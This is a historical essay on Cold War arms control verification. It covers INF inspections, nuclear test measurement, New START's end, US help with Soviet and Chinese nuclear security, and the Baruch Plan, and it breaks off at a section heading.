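An arms inspector also learns things unrelated to the agreement. In 1951 the CIA studied what a mutual count of weapons would reveal. As Coe and Vaynman report, it concluded that freer inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but expose more American secrets. It expected the United States to learn more about general conditions, because Soviet society was so closed, and the Soviet Union to learn a great deal about atomic research.

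Soviet leaders saw the same danger. In 1955 they rejected Eisenhower's proposal for flights over each other's territory as an excuse for spying. But in 1959 they accepted inspections in Antarctica, where they had no military secrets, so they did not object to inspection in principle. American officials sometimes took advantage of Soviet refusals by proposing inspections they would not have accepted at home.

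The agreements of 1972 avoided the problem by limiting silos and submarines, which satellites could count. This approach did not work for the SS-20, a Soviet missile that entered service in 1976. It carried three warheads, could reach any country in Western Europe, and launched from a vehicle that crews could move at night. Satellites could easily miss it, so checking a limit on such missiles required inspectors.

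### From the walkout to Reykjavik

In December 1979 NATO decided to offer Moscow talks on these missiles and to station new American ones in Europe if the talks failed. Two years later Reagan proposed the zero option, under which neither side would have any such missiles. The offer looked one-sided because the Soviet missiles were already in place and the American ones were not. Reagan's secretary of state, Alexander Haig, advised against it because he wanted some American missiles in Europe in any case.

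The Geneva talks had produced nothing by the autumn of 1983, when relations were at their worst for twenty years. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and later that month a Soviet satellite gave a false warning of American missile launches. In November NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in the Able Archer exercise, and some Soviet units in Eastern Europe went on alert. Historians disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack. The first American missiles also arrived in Europe in November, and the Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks.

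In January 1984 Reagan declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He said he wanted to resume talks with Soviet leaders, but "they keep dying on me". Three of them died between November 1982 and March 1985, when Gorbachev took over. By then the two countries' foreign ministers had agreed to restart negotiations. Gorbachev and Reagan met in Geneva in November 1985 and put Reagan's sentence into their joint statement.

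In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Reykjavik, Iceland, and discussed abolishing nuclear weapons altogether. The meeting broke up over Reagan's plans to test missile defences, but they had made more progress on intermediate-range missiles. According to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), they agreed that each country could keep 100 warheads on such missiles, none of them in Europe, and the Soviet side accepted intrusive inspection in principle. On February 28, 1987, Moscow announced it would sign a separate agreement on these missiles without waiting for one on defences. Later that year Gorbachev accepted a complete ban on them and gave up two types of shorter-range missile. A complete ban was easier to check than a limit, because inspectors who found an SS-20 would not have to work out whether it was allowed.

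### Why Gorbachev agreed

George Shultz, who became secretary of state in 1982, thought West Germany's decision to accept the American missiles was the turning point of the Cold War, because it showed Moscow that the NATO allies would stick together. The deployments gave Washington something to trade, but they first ended the talks, and the missiles had been in Europe for more than three years before Gorbachev agreed that both sides should give up such weapons.

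Goodby gives more weight to the Soviet economy, arguing that Gorbachev believed he had to end the Cold War to carry out his plans for reviving the economy. The treaty itself can't have saved much, since the Soviet Union had already paid for the missiles it destroyed. Any large saving had to come later, from the lower military spending that better relations might allow. Economic strain gave Gorbachev a motive, but Brezhnev had kept building missiles while the economy stagnated. The NATO deployments probably influenced the terms more, which were close to Reagan's offer of 1981.

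Soviet leaders had to decide separately whether to accept inspection. In August 1986 the Politburo discussed letting foreign officers observe Soviet troops in Europe. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that the observers would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him. Coe and Vaynman conclude from memoirs and Politburo accounts that these leaders thought that the generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence, and that inspections might embarrass the army but would hardly change the balance of power.

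The result was the Stockholm Document of September 1986, an agreement with the United States and 33 other countries. It let four-officer teams inspect large military exercises, and the host country could not refuse (Harahan 2019, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*). Governments carried out only five of these inspections in 1987, but the agreement gave the Soviet army some practice in receiving inspectors.

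The Americans had proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", with access to almost any site connected with missiles, but now they hesitated. In 1987 Soviet negotiators offered to let inspectors inside missile factories, while the Americans were asking only to post inspectors at the gates. Officials in Washington began to worry about letting Soviet officers into plants that made stealth aircraft and radars, and the CIA recommended no inspections at all. Critics called the original idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it might have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The final treaty limited inspectors to sites on an agreed list.

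### Counting and destroying the missiles

The two governments began by declaring to each other how many missiles and launchers they had and where they kept them, and inspectors then checked the declarations. The declarations listed 130 Soviet sites, some in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and 31 American sites, many in Western Europe. The treaty provided for five kinds of inspection.

| Inspection | Purpose | When |
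|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the declared numbers | First 60 days |
| Elimination | Watch the destruction of missiles and launchers | Within three years |
| Closeout | Confirm that a site had stopped all banned activity | After each site closed |
| Short-notice | Look for banned missiles at current or former sites | 20 a year for the first three years |
| Portal monitoring | Watch the gates of one factory in each country | Day and night for up to 13 years |

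For a short-notice inspection, the host had to take a team of up to ten people to the site within nine hours. Escorts stayed with the inspectors throughout.

Inspections began on July 1, 1988. In the first 60 days, American teams carried out 114 inspections and Soviet teams carried out 31, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That August, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the head of the new American inspection agency, led a team to Kapustin Yar, a Soviet test range, to watch the first destruction of an SS-20. Lajoie recalls in *The INF Treaty* that it started to rain while his inspectors were measuring the missile, and several of them took shelter inside its canister.

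The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Elimination Inspections* lists the 846 missiles that the United States gave up: 443 cruise missiles, 234 Pershing IIs and 169 older Pershing IAs. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846, including 654 SS-20s. Soldiers blew up most of the SS-20s, though each country could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them. Both countries finished in May 1991. By then they had also destroyed 289 American and 825 Soviet launchers, according to International Information Programs, a US government office.

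The Soviet Union therefore destroyed 1,000 more missiles than the United States did. But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that neither country had to destroy the warheads, which it could refit to other weapons. The treaty also did not cover either country's much larger stock of strategic warheads. China benefited from the treaty without signing it, because about 160 SS-20s had been stationed in the eastern Soviet Union, within range of Chinese targets.

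### At the gates of Votkinsk

Votkinsk was a closed city of 100,000 people near the Ural Mountains. Its factory had assembled SS-20s and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railway wagons. Inspectors could have told them apart by opening every canister, but they would also have learned a good deal about one of the newest Soviet missiles.

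The negotiators agreed to tell the missiles apart by the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on an SS-20 and 3.07 metres on an SS-25, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Up to 30 Americans lived beside the plant and patrolled its perimeter, but could not go in. They weighed and measured any wagon big enough to hold a banned missile, and used an X-ray machine called CargoScan to check the length of the stage inside. Eight times a year, they could also look inside a canister of their choice. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

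Inspectors used a different device at military bases. The Soviet Union was turning some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and a canister on an SS-25 launcher might have hidden an SS-20. The SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so American inspectors measured the neutrons coming through the canister and compared them with benchmark readings they had taken at a base of each kind in the summer of 1989. If a reading differed from the SS-25 benchmark by more than 50 per cent, the Soviets had to open the canister, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. The Americans could also pick one canister at random and look inside. Dupree notes in *Radiation detection in treaty verification* that the neutron measurement was the treaty's only check on the nuclear parts of the weapons.

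The X-ray machine led to the most serious quarrel. In early 1990 Soviet officials objected to the machine's safety procedures and to the way the Americans stored its recordings. On March 1 they refused to let a loaded wagon go through the machine. The wagon waited under American guard until March 9, when the Soviets took it away and sent out two more without X-rays. The American secretary of state, James Baker, protested to Shevardnadze. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and changed the procedures, and the machine was running by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Most of these details come from the American agency's historian, who had reason to present its work favourably, but he doesn't play down this dispute.

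### When no inspection is acceptable

Coe and Vaynman's theory of inspection explains why the negotiators took so much trouble over a 20-centimetre difference. Their model sets exact lower and upper limits on how much inspection should reveal. The chance of catching a cheat must be high enough to deter cheating, but the inspecting state must not learn so much that it would do better to break the agreement and attack, or to build weapons that exploit the weaknesses it has found.

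This example uses invented numbers to show how the two conditions can conflict. Suppose state A inspects state B. Compared with keeping the agreement, B gains 60 points if it cheats undetected and loses 40 if A catches it. If A has a chance *p* of catching it, B's expected gain from cheating is 60(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, or 60 − 100*p*. B no longer expects to gain from cheating once *p* reaches 60%.

The agreement is worth 30 points to A. Suppose that if A's inspectors can look at everything, A could gain 60*p* points by exploiting B's secrets, where *p* is the chance of detection. The gain rises with *p* because a more thorough search reveals more. A scanner that shows only a missile's length reveals less at the same chance of detection, so A could gain only 40*p*.

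| Chance of catching B | B's gain from cheating | A's gain from B's secrets, full access | A's gain from B's secrets, scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 60% | 0 | 36 | 24 |
| 70% | −10 | 42 | 28 |
| 80% | −20 | 48 | 32 |

With full access, B can trust A only if the chance of detection is 50% or less, but A can trust B only if the chance is at least 60%. No level of inspection satisfies both, so both keep arming. With the scanner, any chance of detection from 60% to 75% satisfies both. If A's satellites had a 60% chance of catching B on their own, the two could reach an agreement without inspectors, as the superpowers did in 1972.

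Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection revealed no secrets, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because a state worried about cheating could inspect more. Inspection reveals more when the weapon is small, quick to build or hard to tell from civilian goods, because inspectors then have to look in more places. It also reveals more when the inspected state keeps other secrets in those places.

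Coe and Vaynman also apply the theory to earlier and later cases. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They could not agree on limits for armies and aircraft, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors in Iraq, although he had given up his banned weapons programmes by 1996. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams, so a search of his palaces could have helped his enemies find him.

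The theory fits American behaviour on the INF Treaty well, since officials withdrew their own proposal when they saw what it would expose. It explains Soviet behaviour less well. The scanner reduced what inspectors could learn about the SS-25, but the Politburo had overruled Akhromeyev before anyone agreed to use it. Soviet secrets were still as valuable as before, but a new leader who wanted agreements judged the risk differently from his generals, and the theory takes such judgements as given.

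### Measuring each other's explosions

The superpowers had been arguing about nuclear tests for even longer. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate had not approved it, though both governments said they were keeping to it. Throughout the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

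The evidence came from earthquake detectors. Analysts estimated an explosion's size with the formula *M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + a correction, where *M* is the strength of the seismic wave and *q* the size of the explosion in kilotons (van der Vink and Paine, *The Politics of Verification*, 1993). *A* and *B* came from earlier tests, most of them in Nevada. Hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of the wave, while the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan does not, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same size. In 1965 the uncorrected formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska. Government advisers accepted in 1977 that Soviet tests needed a correction, but to be safe they chose one about half as large as the data suggested.

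Some error would have remained even with the right correction. Of all the estimates for a 150-kiloton test, 95% would fall between 75 and 300. A 300-kiloton test had only one chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 kilotons or less, and the same chance of being estimated at 600 or more. Reagan's officials nevertheless told Congress that, because of this error, the Soviet Union could test at twice the limit without the United States being able to tell. Using several independent kinds of wave reduces the error. With *n* kinds, an error factor of 2 shrinks to 2 raised to the power 1/√*n*, about 1.6 for two kinds and 1.5 for three.

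Reagan wanted another method, called CORRTEX. Engineers drilled a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lowered an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and they calculated the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortened. The method required foreign technicians to work at a nuclear test site. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try it in a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each country would host one explosion and both would take measurements at each site. The experiment gave scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories their first chance to work together, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

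The first explosion was in Nevada on August 17, 1988. CORRTEX measured it at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. Soviet seismic instruments, which American officials had called unreliable, measured it at 140, which TASS said was the planned size. TASS ran the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'". The American negotiator, Paul Robinson, said the test was clearly below the limit and neither side had a problem with it. The difference was well within the error that Washington had claimed for CORRTEX. But the result did not suggest that CORRTEX was much better than seismic measurement, and congressional analysts had reached a similar conclusion that year.

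The second explosion took place at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on September 14. The White House said that day that the two tests had shown CORRTEX to be effective and "nonintrusive" (Reagan Library, 1988). Lamb, a physicist, describes it as more intrusive than seismic methods, and the hole ten metres from the bomb strongly supports that description. The US government would not release the size of the Soviet explosion, although Moscow had given permission.

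Van der Vink and Paine think the Reagan administration favoured CORRTEX to delay a ban on all tests. The cable works only beside an explosion that the host has announced, so it could not detect a secret one. Paine worked for an environmental group that wanted a total ban, but a Pentagon official who had just left the administration said much the same in 1988. Whatever the administration's motive, the experiment settled the argument over checking the 1974 treaty, which the Senate approved on September 25, 1990, with new verification rules.

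### From START I to the end of New START

Negotiators on long-range weapons had been closely watching the inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna. On July 31, 1991, Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush signed START I, which limited each country to 6,000 strategic warheads under the treaty's counting rules. It took effect in 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up. The treaty let inspectors choose a missile and count the warheads under its nose cone, which the 1972 agreements had not allowed. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design.

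Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in May 2001, after 1,391 had been carried out, according to the Acronym Institute. In 2014 the State Department accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new land-based cruise missile, and it repeated the charge every year until 2018. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own. American intelligence had found the missile without inspectors, much as it had found the Krasnoyarsk radar. This time, however, no leader in Moscow wanted another agreement enough to give way. On February 2, 2019, the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. President Donald Trump also complained that China, which was free to build such missiles, had not signed the treaty.

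New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year. Inspectors carried neutron detectors to check their hosts' claims that certain objects were non-nuclear. Both governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its part in the treaty in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

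In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called for a new and better treaty instead, and New START expired on February 5, 2026, with no agreement to replace it. Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. But this promise does not provide for inspections or data exchanges, and either government can abandon the limits at any time.

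### Why China stays out

Trump wanted any new arms control agreement to include China. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, describes the American worry that the United States now has to deter two major nuclear powers at once, and that what deters one may not deter the other. Trachtenberg doubts that arms control can help. The lead American negotiator of New START has proposed separate, parallel talks with Russia and China.

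China has refused to join three-way limits. In early 2025 outside researchers estimated that it had about 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each had more than 5,000, including retired ones. Beijing says the two largest powers should cut first. In 2020 a Chinese official said China would gladly take part if the United States came down to its level. China held one round of talks on nuclear arms with Washington in November 2023, then suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. When New START expired, China's foreign ministry repeated that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage.

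China's arsenal is still smaller than the other two, but the gap has been shrinking because China's has grown quickly and theirs have not. Inspection is probably another obstacle. A country with a few hundred warheads depends more on hiding them than one with thousands does, so it would be harmed more if an inspector learned where they were.

Even without that problem, three countries cannot easily agree on numbers. Russia expects equality with the United States. If the United States also insists on matching Russia and China combined, China would have to accept a limit of zero.

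## Sharing nuclear safety technology with a rival

An enemy's nuclear weapons are dangerous even when its government does not want to use them. A rebellious officer might launch one, a plane crash might set one off, or a thief might sell the plutonium inside. It can make sense to help the enemy prevent this, as long as the help does not make its weapons better. The United States let the Soviet Union learn about the coded locks on American weapons in the 1960s, and after 1991 it spent billions of dollars securing the weapons the Soviet Union had left behind. When China asked for the locks in 1982, the United States refused.

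### Locks on American bombs

The case for these locks, known as permissive action links, grew out of the congressional inspection of NATO bases in 1960. The visitors found foreign pilots in Germany and Turkey sitting in planes loaded with American nuclear bombs and ready to take off. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry at the German base said he would shoot if the pilot tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb rather than the pilot.

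According to the National Security Archive, officials worried that allies might seize a weapon or that someone might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one". Kennedy's order, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), covered all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American forces.

An early lock for missiles was an electromechanical switch inside the warhead. The warhead would not arm until the crew plugged in a portable device and entered a four-digit code. A thief would probably try to wire around the switch rather than guess the code, so designers buried the switch deep in the weapon. Later locks disabled the weapon if someone tampered with them or entered too many wrong codes.

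These locks prevent unauthorised use but not accidents. A bomb in a fire or a plane crash needs other protection, such as a "one-point safe" design, in which an accidental explosion at any single point in the conventional explosive will not cause a significant nuclear blast.

How well the locks work also depends on the people who use them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that for years the Air Force set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied it.

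### Telling Moscow

A Soviet missile fired without Moscow's permission would do as much damage as any other, and Washington might not believe it was a mistake. American officials hoped the Soviet Union would take precautions similar to their own. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the new locks on American nuclear weapons in a public speech at an arms control conference in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

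Soviet officials could learn from the speech that the locks existed and what they were for. McNaughton did not explain the circuits or how designers kept a thief from bypassing them. Those details would have revealed something about the inside of American warheads. Soviet engineers could manage without the details because they knew their own warheads and could design their own switches.

The Soviet Union later fitted locks to its weapons, but it is unclear how much the American example influenced this decision. Soviet leaders already distrusted their officers enough to have put the KGB in charge of guarding warheads.

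### Paying to secure the Soviet arsenal

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left strategic nuclear weapons in four countries. On paper, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had the third, fourth and eighth largest arsenals in the world, although Moscow kept the launch codes. Many guards and scientists were not being paid. American officials feared that someone would steal a warhead, that uranium or plutonium would disappear from a poorly guarded laboratory, or that weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad.

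A few weeks earlier, Congress had agreed to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its budget on these dangers. Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, sponsored the measure. The programme paid for equipment and contractors to cut up missiles and bombers, blow up silos, improve security at storage sites and carry warheads by rail. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their warheads to Russia.

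DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), from the Pentagon agency that ran much of the programme, gives the totals up to May 31, 2013.

| | Number in about 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 |

The programme also improved security at 24 weapons storage sites and paid for 616 train shipments of warheads. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency reported that it had secured hundreds of sites and facilities holding warheads or nuclear material (NNSA, 2007). According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency also helped Russia close its plutonium-producing reactors.

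These numbers may overstate what the money achieved. "Deactivated" means taken out of service, and Russia did not let Americans watch its workers dismantle the warheads. START I would have required Russia to scrap many of the missiles anyway, though perhaps more slowly. The dismantling was also largely over by 2010. *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* gives Lugar's count for that year as 7,599 deactivated warheads, only 17 fewer than the 2013 total. Train shipments rose from 493 to 616 between 2010 and 2013.

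### The Russian weapons laboratories

Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls how Los Alamos, which he directed from 1986 to 1997, began working directly with Russia's weapons laboratories in 1992. Some of the scientists already knew each other from the joint test measurements of 1988. The two sides started with basic research, including fusion experiments driven by explosives, because it was the easiest way to build trust. They later moved to more sensitive work on protecting nuclear material.

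The two sides met as equals. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, so each had something to teach the other. The Russian laboratories badly needed money, and many of their scientists were leaving or taking up civilian work.

As Russia recovered, it needed American money less, and its officials came to dislike taking aid and giving Americans access to military sites. In 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement behind the Nunn–Lugar programme, and the agreement expired in June 2013. A narrower agreement allowed some work on nuclear material to continue. Then Russia seized Crimea, and by January 2015 Russian officials had told the Americans that Russia would protect its stored weapons-grade material without their help.

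For most of this period Russia was a weakened former rival that needed American help. The programme is therefore weaker evidence that a state will help an active enemy than the 1962 disclosure is.

### China's request

In 1982 Agnew, who had by then left Los Alamos to run a private company, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts let him walk through the tunnels and take home pieces of rock, which Los Alamos wanted for interpreting seismic signals from Chinese tests. The hosts also asked for help with permissive action links.

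The Energy Department refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. That reading was doubtful, because the treaty's ban on such help does not cover recognised nuclear powers like China. Agnew thought the decision very short-sighted.

Chinese scientists remained interested in nuclear safety technology. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues told the Energy Department that China's designers had put reliability first and depended on careful handling to prevent accidents. Chinese warheads were apparently not one-point safe and did not use the newer explosives that are hard to set off by accident. Hecker's team thought Russia might by then have helped China with locks.

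In July 1994 the State Department approved exchanges between American and Chinese laboratories. That October Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang, the centre of China's nuclear weapons research. Their hosts were particularly interested in making weapons safer by design. China tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur that week, though Hecker did not know it at the time.

The US government limited the programme to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material, excluding weapons safety. Officials from six agencies supervised the exchanges. Most officials worried about Chinese spying and China's possible links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. Within these limits, the work went well. In June 1998, American and Chinese specialists spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material.

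### The Cox Report

In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information on the W-88, an American submarine missile warhead. Three years later a committee of the House of Representatives under Christopher Cox, a Republican, which was investigating the transfer of missile technology to China, extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. It concluded in January 1999 that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads.

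In March 1999 the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged him with spying but persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him.

Hecker considers Lee's security violations serious but says that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. He has an obvious interest in defending the laboratory he once ran. Still, China had obtained American secrets from some source. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded in April 1999 that espionage had probably sped up China's weapons development. It thought China had more likely used the information to improve its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also noted that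 contacts between laboratories could help with safety and nonproliferation, but Congress ignored this point. China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories.

From 2003 the two sides tried to resume cooperation. The Chinese general in charge, Qian Shaojun, wanted a letter from Washington stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. Linton Brooks, the head of the American agency responsible for the laboratories, could get the Bush administration to agree that it had been legal but not that it had been beneficial. The wording mattered to Qian because the Cox Report had humiliated China's weapons scientists. Many Chinese people, including some of the scientists' relatives, believed the scientists had copied American work.

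Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes recovered. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the United States and China improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material, and in 2016 they opened a joint nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. NTI, an American non-profit, reports that competition between the two governments has since derailed official work in this field (NTI 2026). Experts from both countries met unofficially at the centre in July 2026.

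### Simple ideas and complex systems

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the kind of technology helps explain this uneven record. People can pass on a simple idea, such as putting a coded switch in a warhead, by talking about it. A complex system depends on skills that engineers learn by working together, such as fitting an electronic lock into a particular warhead without making it less reliable. Sharing such a system requires close technical cooperation and therefore much more trust.

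The 1962 disclosure fits this theory well. Washington and Moscow had little trust in each other, but McNaughton did not need trust to describe an idea in public. The Russian programme fits too, since scientists began with basic research and took on sensitive work as they came to know each other. But Russia's weakness also explains a good deal, because its laboratories needed money and Americans feared what would happen if the laboratories did not get it. The scientists' friendships did not keep the programme going after 2014.

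China is a harder case for Ding's argument. By the 1980s, American locks were much more complex than those of 1962, so a speech would not have been enough to share the technology, and Ding's argument would attribute the refusal to low trust. But in 1994 scientists from the two countries had known each other for years and wanted to work together on safety. Their governments stopped them, which supports Hecker's view that politics and bureaucratic control were to blame. Ding's theory can allow for this if the trust that matters is between governments, but it is then harder to distinguish from the ordinary observation that governments do not share secrets with states they distrust.

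The civilian work suggests that secrecy is a bigger obstacle to sharing safety technology than complexity. A system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material is complex, and specialists had to demonstrate it in person. American and Chinese specialists did so in 1998 and again in 2005, when their weapons laboratories were barely in contact. They could do this because such a system reveals little about warheads. A modern warhead lock is both complex and secret, so either could explain the refusal to share it.

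### Could help make things worse?

A government with safer weapons may feel free to move more of them into the field. The American record supports this worry. Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies and resumed only once there were plans to fit them with locks. American commanders resisted the locks for a long time, and accepted them partly because the locks would let them disperse weapons more widely in a crisis.

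Whether the danger rises depends on how much the locks reduce the risk and how many more weapons the owner deploys. Suppose each unlocked weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of unauthorised use in a year, and a lock reduces that to 1 in 100,000. With 100 weapons in the field, the yearly risk falls from about 1% to 0.1%. If the owner then deploys 500 weapons, the risk is about 0.5%, still half the original level. It would exceed that level only with more than 1,000 weapons. But locks don't prevent crashes and fires, and having five times as many weapons in the field makes the risk of an accident roughly five times as high. A government that helps a rival with locks therefore has good reason to help with accident safety too.

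The other main objection is that help reveals secrets. An engineer who explains how to bury a lock inside a warhead also explains something about the warhead. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) raises a similar concern about sharing AI safety methods. One answer is to share only the principle, as McNaughton did. Another is to provide things that reveal little about weapons, such as fences, alarms and railway wagons. American officials used a third approach with France in the 1970s, according to a 1989 article by the political scientist Richard Ullman. French scientists described their work, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track.

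Refusing to help a rival may not keep the knowledge from it. China demonstrated the safer explosives in a nuclear test in July 1996 without American help. Its weapons scientists had been working with Russian laboratories since the early 1990s and were still doing so in 2020.

The country receiving help also gives away secrets. Five Americans toured Lop Nur and other Chinese weapons sites in 1990. Only two were full weapons scientists. The other three were connected with foreign intelligence analysis, and their Chinese hosts apparently knew this. Hecker thinks the visits of the 1990s gave the United States a better view of China's weapons programme than it had ever had, but it lost that view in 1999.

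## Two failures: the Baruch Plan and the Biological Weapons Convention

Rivals have also recognised a shared danger and failed to deal with it. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both called for international action on atomic weapons, but neither would accept the other's plan. In 1972 they signed a ban on biological weapons, and the Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme into the largest in history.

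### International ownership of the atom

The first proposals for controlling nuclear weapons came before anyone had built one. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Moscow about the American project and start talks on control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that Bohr had little effect on Roosevelt, except to make him wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. That September two senior government science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

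In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. To prepare the American position, the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, then its second-ranking official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. Their consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote most of the committee's March 1946 report.

The consultants concluded that inspection alone would not work. A reactor that generates power also makes plutonium, so an inspector would have to judge what the owner meant to do with the plutonium. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium, run the mines and refineries, and make all the material that could go into a bomb. Countries could still do research and run power reactors, using fuel that the authority supplied. Any national uranium mine or enrichment plant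 would break the rules, so nobody would have to prove what it was for.

The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have them all if the agreement collapsed. It would also do its own research. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. It had one serious technical flaw, the belief that the authority could treat reactor fuel to make it useless for bombs, which is impossible.

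### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch kept the proposed authority but changed much of the rest. He presented his version on June 14, 1946, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a very different plan.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
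|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The authority owns and runs them | Private industry, with licences or inspection | No international ownership |
| First step | Set up the authority | Survey uranium resources | Ban atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Transfer in phases once the authority exists | Give up in stages as controls take effect | Destroy within three months |
| Punishment | Left open | By the United Nations, with no veto | Under each country's own laws |

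In the text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. Since any permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment, he wanted to remove the veto in atomic matters. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called this "unrealistic".

Acheson and the commentator Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not the Security Council had voted. The Soviet Union had more reason to care, because most members of the United Nations in 1946 sided with Washington and, without a veto, could declare the Soviet Union a violator and authorise an attack. Baruch had also praised the veto's removal so loudly that he had little room to compromise.

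### Who goes first

The order of steps was a deeper problem. In September 1946 Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium deposits. Baruch's survey of Soviet uranium and laboratories would make it show both at the start, while the United States kept its bombs, factories, long-range aircraft and overseas bases as it decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could abandon the process halfway, having learned a great deal and given up little. The survey would also have identified targets for American bombers.

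Gromyko's plan favored the Soviet Union instead, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. American leaders were sending most of their army home and counted on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe. They refused to give it up without working controls, as OSTI's *International Control* explains.

A simultaneous exchange would not have made the two countries equal either. The United States could have destroyed its bombs, but its engineers would still have known how to make them. If the agreement had broken down after five years, the United States could have started again from far ahead. The best answer anyone offered was to spread the authority's plants around the world, though it would have been harder to spread the engineers' experience.

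Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector can sometimes solve such problems by reporting only whether a state is complying. The Atomic Development Authority would have been roughly this kind of inspector, but the arrangement works only if both sides trust the inspector, and Stalin did not want any foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union.

### The vote and Stalin's cables

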